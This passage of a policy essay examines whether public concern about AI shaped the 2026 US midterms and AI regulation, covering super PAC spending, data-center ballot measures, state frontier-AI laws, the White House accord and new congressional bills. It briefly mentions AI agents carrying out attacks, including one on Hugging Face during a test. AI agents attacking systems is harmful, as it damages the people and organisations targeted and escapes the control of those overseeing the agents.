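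The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in September 2026, mostly because concern grew among Democrats (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*). People can also see a data center and vote on it. A Quinnipiac professor quoted by EconoTimes said AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

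Candidates used local grievances in the same way. In Pennsylvania, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement saying that big companies had come before, "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). Her argument is about the region's history with industry and would work just as well against a chemical plant.

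### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs took opposing sides on AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

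By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (NDTV Profit). Two of its races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published these figures, so its wins could rise to 43. One was the Senate race in Mississippi, where the group backed the Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith and only dozens of votes separated the candidates the morning after the election.

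These win rates, 59% and at least 85%, are weak evidence of which side had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the example of a cryptocurrency group that endorsed 39 candidates in 2024. Forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning and about five more at least a 75% chance. Even if the endorsements had changed nothing, those 32 candidates would on average have won at least 28 races (27 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.75 ≈ 28), or 88%.

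The networks also spent most of their money long before November. Five days before the election, Sledge reported from federal records that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources think the industry pulled back because it saw how unpopular AI had become. But the networks might have concentrated on primaries anyway, since money has more effect when fewer people vote and party loyalty doesn't settle the result.

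*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which puts the two networks' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures add up to $117 million, probably because they include spending the tracker leaves out, such as on races for state office. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race to support Byron Donalds, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

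#### Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June primary for a Democratic House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and he lost.

Bores's defeat does not prove that the industry could end a career, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who cared about AI therefore had little reason to prefer either man on that issue. Bores also had nearly twice as much super PAC money supporting him as opposing him, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race.

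Leading the Future also lost some support because of the win. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI employees, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

#### Darline Graham

In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

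This is the best single case for the view that ties to the AI industry hurt a candidate. But the money arrived because the seat was already in danger, so it can't have been the original cause of her trouble. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). And Democrats won Senate seats that night in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, where the AI networks had spent far less or nothing.

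White's headline finding, that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio. Without Ohio, they spent about $11 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

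### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Miller and colleagues called the results a warning to politicians who side with the industry. Chow wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centers helped fuel Democratic victories. Many of the people who made this claim most forcefully stood to gain from it, including Bores, the heads of Public First and Guardrails Alliance (both super PACs that want stricter rules), and Democrats who would like a mandate. Climate Power, an environmental group, publicized a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026), though an advantage on the issue doesn't show that it won them votes.

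Direct votes on data centers are much stronger evidence. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit them, ranging from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to a ban in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo. Some passed in Republican states such as Kansas and North Dakota. Ballot measures have no party labels or candidates, so these results show that opposition to data centers decides votes when data centers are the only question.

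It is harder to show that this opposition changed votes for Congress. In the August survey, people who opposed data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate to the Republican by 48% to 25%. A gap of that kind could appear even if nobody had changed their vote, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers, by 76% to 52%. ABC's breakdown by sex implies that Democrats won about 54% of the national House vote and Republicans 44%, or 55% to 45% without the others. If all those voters had chosen on other grounds, and Democratic and Republican voters opposed data centers at the rates in the survey, the Democratic share among opponents would have been

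(0.55 × 0.76) / (0.55 × 0.76 + 0.45 × 0.52) ≈ 0.64

The survey's actual figure was 66% of those who named one of the two parties. This calculation is approximate because it leaves out independents and compares August with November, but it suggests that ordinary party loyalty and a good year for Democrats explain most of the gap. The researchers found that opposition to data centers was still associated with voting Democratic after they accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, but they don't say how strongly. The causation could also run the other way, since Trump promoted data centers loudly and people who turned against him may then have turned against data centers too.

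#### A national wave

The main rival explanation is that voters were angry with Trump and high prices and would have rejected his party whatever it said about AI. In early results, 38% of voters approved of him, and about six in ten said he was a factor in their vote (CBS News, 2026). AP found that about four in ten voted partly to oppose him, while just under two in ten wanted to support him.

Boak and colleagues report that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about eight in ten of these people voted Democratic. Those Democratic voters made up about 53% of all voters (2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53), nearly all of the Democrats' 54%. This doesn't prove that the economy caused their votes, because people who already dislike a president also judge his economy harshly. But it does mean that nearly all Democratic voters had an obvious motive other than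 AI. CBS News's (2026) explanation of how Democrats won doesn't mention AI.

The pattern of gains also fits a wave election. Democrats improved among young, Hispanic and Black voters, moderates and people with low incomes, and took Senate seats in states as different as Texas, Iowa and North Carolina (WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026)). Young adults are more likely than older ones to call AI bad for society, so AI could have contributed to their swing, but it is a less likely explanation for a swing across so many groups and places.

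The two super PAC networks provide a rough test of whether voters punished friends of the AI industry in particular. If they had, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than Republicans backed by Leading the Future. But Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either side lost. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in his primary, and he lost in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, held a hotly contested seat. Party predicted these results better than a candidate's AI backers did. The test is weak, because there were few such races and many voters won't have known who paid for the ads.

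Data centers may have had a larger effect on what candidates said. As the election approached, many Republicans distanced themselves from unrestricted construction, according to the researchers in Talking Points Memo. If that shift kept voters who disliked data centers from leaving the party, no comparison of results would show the issue's influence.

#### Electricity bills and jobs

Higher bills and lost jobs are possible reasons for voters to punish the AI industry, though they are sometimes offered as alternatives to the idea that voters punished it. Someone who votes against a supporter of data centers because electricity has become expensive is punishing the industry over the price of electricity rather than the danger to humanity.

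Utility bills probably helped Democrats mostly as part of the cost of living, with data centers as one of several things voters blamed. Voters of both parties told CBS that they were concerned about affording utilities. In the August survey, one respondent said that local water and power prices had more than doubled since a data center arrived, but only 10% mentioned such costs as a reason for opposing data centers. Voters also blamed high prices in general on Trump's tariffs, the war in Iran and his broken promise to bring prices down.

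More people worry about AI's effect on jobs than on bills, but the link to votes is weaker. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. The published exit poll results don't show how people with this concern voted or whether it influenced their vote.

### How many votes came from fear of catastrophe

In that October poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, the smallest share for any of the five dangers reported. The share for hacking was 73%. Extinction was a high risk according to 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. That gap is wider than earlier surveys found on AI's general danger to society, and it makes any effect on the vote even harder to judge, because people who fear extinction were already more likely to be Democrats.

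No published exit poll question connects fear of catastrophe with a vote, so nobody can attribute a specific share of the result to that fear. Older surveys allow a guess at how many voters both cared about AI and worried mainly about losing control of it. Pew asked people who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason, and 17% wrote about losing control. If the same share of the 6% who put AI among their top two issues in the spring of 2026 had that worry, they made up about 1% of voters. If the same share of the 35% who told AP-NORC that AI was important to their vote did, the figure is about 6%.

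Most of those people would have voted the same way regardless. If one in ten changed their vote, which is purely an assumption, fear of losing control of AI changed between 0.1% and 0.6% of votes. That could decide a race as close as the one in Mississippi, but it can't explain a national lead of about 10 points. Pew's figure dates from 2025, before AI agents had attacked anyone, and some voters may have had a catastrophe in mind without naming it as their main worry.

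Candidates gave voters few chances to choose on this issue. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention extinction in his victory speech, after winning by 59% to 41%. He said technology executives "build bunkers" while warning that their own product could end humanity. But he used the danger mainly to criticize rich men, much like the people in Stone's British focus groups who blamed billionaires more than machines.

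## Whether policy follows public opinion on AI

Elections are only one way public opinion can affect policy. Officials may also act because they expect voters to punish them later, because an accident forces them to address an issue, or because organized groups press them. Most Americans have favored more control of AI since at least 2023. California and New York have passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but Congress still has not.

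### How opinion is supposed to reach officials

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate "streams": problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes the national mood and election results. A law becomes possible when the streams meet, and an accident or an election can briefly bring them together. On this account, a steady majority for AI regulation won't produce a law by itself, and officials will act after a shock, using a proposal that somebody has already written.

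Events seem to explain only part of what Congress did on AI in 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft AI bill ready by June 4, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five weeks later, so the attack did not prompt the draft. In September, three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, and LaCasse cites sources who said their main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The resignation seems to have influenced these senators more than three years of polls had, though the polls may have made the subject feel safe to take up.

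Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) describes how policy affects opinion in turn. Wlezien studied American attitudes to government spending and found that when spending rose, fewer people wanted more of it. Applied to AI, his model is

demand for more regulation = preferred level − current level

Suppose people want regulation at level 8 on a ten-point scale and the government provides level 3. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 5. A new law that raises the level to 5 cuts demand to 3. But if AI also becomes more dangerous and people now want level 10, demand returns to 5, and a pollster would see no change. A law also reduces demand only if people notice it. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien argued in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) that federal systems make policy changes harder to follow, because voters can't easily tell which government did what.

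In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that business usually got what it wanted on issues that voters paid little attention to. Politicians had little reason to learn the details of these issues, so they relied on managers' expertise. When voters pay attention, that expertise gives business less influence. If he is right, AI companies will lose more often as AI matters more to voters, but will keep their influence over technical details such as audit standards.

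### Gilens and Page, and the reply

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) provides the best-known evidence on whose opinions influence policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of interest groups.

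Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. Each coefficient measures how strongly policy outcomes move with one group's preferences when the other groups' preferences stay the same. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

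Bashir (2015) replied that the model can't reliably separate the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent, because the two groups usually want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. To test the method, Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations, but gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method estimated average citizens' influence as essentially zero. When he lowered the correlation, these errors disappeared.

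The two income groups were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, about 10% of the total. Average citizens got the outcome they wanted in 47% of them. This contradicts the popular summary that the rich nearly always win, but it doesn't show that average citizens had influence. When the groups disagreed, average citizens preferred the status quo more often than the affluent did, and most proposed changes fail, so they would have gotten their way in many of these cases even if the government had ignored everyone.

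That tendency to leave policy unchanged is the most useful finding for AI. When at least 80% of average citizens wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, and when at least 80% of affluent citizens wanted one, it happened 52% of the time. So even if legislators treated AI like any other issue, the 79% support that the University of Maryland survey found for testing AI before use would not make a law likely.

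The division between voters and companies may matter more for AI than the one between rich and average citizens. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, support for AI regulation rose with income and education. A household at the 90th percentile of income is also a poor proxy for a technology investor. Gilens and Page's figure for interest groups is therefore more relevant. Bashir leaves that finding mostly intact, although he notes that business groups' greater weight depended on their larger number in the data.

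### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium. Nearly three in five likely voters had opposed it in a poll for Common Sense Media, so the Senate's vote matched majority opinion.

But the margin is weak evidence of what senators wanted. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort for a moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Once the moratorium was bound to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it. Many state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups had also campaigned against it, and senators may have been listening to them rather than to the public.

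The vote doesn't fit Culpepper's account well. Few Americans were following the subject in July 2025, judging by online searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August. Yet the industry lost badly. A likely reason is that its opponents had expertise and influence of their own. Even without press coverage, for example, state attorneys general could understand how a ban on state laws would affect their offices.

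The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the commission has the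 power to override state law.

Technology companies object on practical grounds to the volume of state AI legislation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes preemption would bring. The estimate is therefore mostly a restatement of its belief that state laws greatly slow AI down.

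Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would impose federal duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal rules would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, half of voters chose the middle option, which was to have state rules until Congress passes a law. The original bill is compatible with that option if those voters think the federal law is good enough, but no pollster has asked them whether the FRONTIER Act is.

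### What the states enacted

California offers the closest thing to a natural experiment, because the same legislator, Scott Wiener, tried to regulate AI developers twice within about a year. His SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them legally liable if their failures contributed to a disaster. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

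Poll results on SB 1047 varied with the sponsor. The AI Policy Institute found that roughly 60 to 70% of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% for and 46% against. Newsom could have cited either result. Question wording probably explains most of the difference, since few respondents can have known about the bill beforehand.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law covers the same subject but drops the most contested duties. It requires companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, but some trade groups still objected. Nothing suggests that Californians' opinions changed much in that year, so opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. The second bill was milder, and an expert report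 that Newsom commissioned after the veto had recommended much of what it contained. This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists refine proposals until politicians can accept them.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul signed it days after Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, even though states that passed such laws risked losing federal money.

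White House pressure worked in Utah, a Republican state. Republican Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Republican voters evidently didn't punish him for defying the White House, though local matters may have decided the race.

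In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. That spring, by contrast, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, that CCIA had asked him to veto. Public opinion does little to explain these differences, since respondents in every state leaned towards stronger rules in the CHIP50 survey.

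Most of these state laws have little to do with catastrophe. Colorado's law concerns AI in decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and a California rule that takes effect in January 2027 covers similar decisions. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard that companies follow nationally.

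### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

The accord was close to voluntary review, the option that voters liked less in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. It was still a response to public worry, coming after a summer of attacks by AI agents and five weeks before an election in which the president's party was in trouble. It let the administration address that worry without a new law and placed little burden on the companies.

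The accord also provides a small test of the thermostatic model. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ran from about the day after the signing to October 5, most voters still faulted the administration's handling of the risks, and majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation. The accord evidently didn't satisfy the demand for rules, though the poll has no earlier results for the same questions, and many respondents may not have heard of the accord.

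The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | What polls showed | What organised interests wanted | Outcome | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Majority for or against, depending on the sponsor | Large AI companies and investors opposed it | Vetoed | High: safety plans, shutdown ability and liability |
| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Nearly 60% opposed | Technology industry for, state officials and child-safety groups against | Senate removed it, 99–1 | Indirect: left states free to act |
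| SB 53, California, 2025 | More people feared weak federal rules than excessive ones (CHIP50) | Anthropic for, some trade groups against | Enacted | Moderate: disclosure and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | As in California | AI investors opposed it and later spent against its co-author, Alex Bores | Enacted in a milder form | Moderate: much like SB 53 |
| HB 286, Utah, 2026 | As in California | White House opposed it | Died in the state Senate | Moderate: much like SB 53 |
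| AI Act, Colorado, 2026 | As in California | xAI and the Justice Department sued | Replaced with a weaker law | Low: mostly everyday decisions |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Required review preferred to voluntary, 65–22 | AI companies signed it | Voluntary promises | Uncertain: depends on the auditors |

Public opinion was most successful when it opposed change. Congress had to act to preempt state laws, and it never did. Supporters of safety rules had to get new laws passed, and they succeeded only with bills that large developers could accept. The cases are few, and activists and journalists remember the prominent ones, but the pattern resembles the status quo bias in Gilens and Page's data more than close responsiveness to the public or complete control by business.

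Public attention explains part of the rest. Utah's bill failed and Colorado's law was narrowed before the summer's attacks, while the accord and Trahan's stricter draft came afterward. Even then, greater attention led the companies to make a promise before it led to any legal duty.

### Britain and the European Union

Britons support regulation at least as much as Americans do. In Stone's survey, 85% of adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Yet *Artificial intelligence update*, a UK government statement published on September 7, 2026, lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

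The explanations for American inaction don't fit Britain well. A British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, without facing a presidential veto or a filibuster, the rule that lets a minority of US senators block most bills. Ministers seem not to have made AI regulation a priority, perhaps because they want investment from AI companies or good relations with Washington. That choice would carry little political risk if the issue sways few votes, and the next general election is not due until 2029.

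The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties address catastrophic risk more directly than anything in US federal law. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before most Europeans had any view about advanced AI. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations.

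The EU's law owes more to officials who had the power to regulate products and were used to doing so than to public demand. Officials can also delay it without a change in public opinion. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Despite similar majorities in public opinion, the EU has a detailed law, the UK an unkept promise and the US a voluntary accord. This comparison can't isolate the effect of institutions, since the three political systems differ in much else, including how many frontier developers they host.

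### Whether policy should follow opinion closely

Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort, and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion. His argument is stronger for AI than for most subjects. More than half of Verasight's respondents said they didn't know enough to say whom they trusted more on safety. These people can still want AI to be safe, but they are unlikely to know which audit would detect a dangerous model.

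The majorities' preferences are also vague. A voter who wants "guardrails" could be content with SB 53, a licensing agency or a required shutdown switch, which differ greatly in cost and effect. A legislator can therefore claim public support for almost any bill. No pollster could sensibly ask the public about the details that decide whether a law works, such as whether its duties begin at 10²⁶ operations or apply before a model's release.

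Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a related case in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. He thinks the likelihood of a presidential veto is useful because it should push a Congress that wants heavy regulation towards lighter rules that meet the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. That is a good argument for a veto if the danger from AI is modest, but if the danger is severe, a veto would block a law that was needed.

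The democratic reply is that experts know more about how AI works but have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Whether a 1% chance of disaster is worth faster medical research is partly a question of values, and everyone would bear the consequences. AI companies have the most technical knowledge and the strongest interest in the answer. If legislators leave the matter to specialists, they are often leaving it to people who work or have worked for those companies.

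Public ignorance is also less of an obstacle than it seems. The Maryland survey measured support for testing after respondents had read arguments on both sides. Reading them didn't make the respondents experts, but the result suggests that their preference would survive an ordinary public debate.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Congress has denied people that debate. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives met senators without the press or the public. The resulting report concentrated on funding for AI and included little about guardrails. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy helped defeat several bills, because nobody outside the forums understood why the bills mattered. Republican opposition could explain those failures just as well,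 and Schumer blames it. But the forums are a good example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

The public could reasonably decide the aims, such as whether testing should be compulsory and who should bear the risk, while specialists work out the means in the open. But aims and means are hard to separate. SB 53's seemingly technical casualty threshold, for example, reflects a judgment about which harms deserve the state's attention. Voters also normally correct a bad policy by replacing the people who made it, and after an irreversible catastrophe they might not get the chance. This is a reason for officials to act before the public demands it, but equally a reason not to let them take such risks on the public's behalf.

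### Proposals since the election

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if they all voted together. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 more House members.

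Trump shows no sign of wanting a strict law. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes him as being "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Still, members of both parties have made proposals, several of which directly concern catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review, describes most of the proposals in the table.

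| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Require audits, risk assessments and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu | Require developers to keep the ability to shut systems down; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
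| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist; add criminal penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency is in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner | Create a federal process to test and verify models |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan | Make developers liable for harm their systems cause through conduct that would be unlawful for a person |

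Senator John Hickenlooper asked his party to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. He made the request in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for majority leader (Hickenlooper (2026)). He wrote that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election and named AI safety as one of three priorities. The letter is unusually direct evidence that a legislator is acting with future voters in mind, regardless of what can be learned from exit polls about the voters of 2026.

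Among these bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to what polls suggest most people want, since voters preferred guardrails to a ban on more powerful AI. Its emergency power would also cover a company's internal use of a model, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's bill would give the government shutdown power only after a catastrophic incident, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

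Sanders intends to reintroduce his ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His bill would let the government break up companies that violate it and imprison their executives for decades. It defines superintelligence by several abilities, including speeding up AI research and entering secured systems without permission. If any one ability were enough, some 2026 systems might already qualify. The bill is far from becoming law, but it could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate.

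Obernolte wanted the FRONTIER Act partly to replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's new version would instead let stricter state laws stand, and it adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Stricter rules are easier to pass in the House elected in November, but a bill that gives Republicans and the industry nothing they want will struggle to win the four Republican senators it needs.

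Some Republicans may be willing to work with Democrats on AI regulation. Cruz, who championed the moratorium in 2025, told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). In early 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation, so Republicans who want to hold those seats have some reason to compromise.

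Democrats also disagree about how to proceed. Hickenlooper proposed a special Senate committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, preferred a joint committee with the House and promised to pursue basic safety legislation, including mandatory independent evaluations, within 100 days (IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*). Senators re-elected Schumer on December 1. He had promised an "ambitious AI agenda" but set no deadline. Some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a special House panel because it would take work from their committees.

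Policy is moving faster on local grievances than on catastrophic risk. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centers. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on its response.

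Congress can hold hearings and conduct investigations without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but from January those leaders will be able to issue subpoenas.
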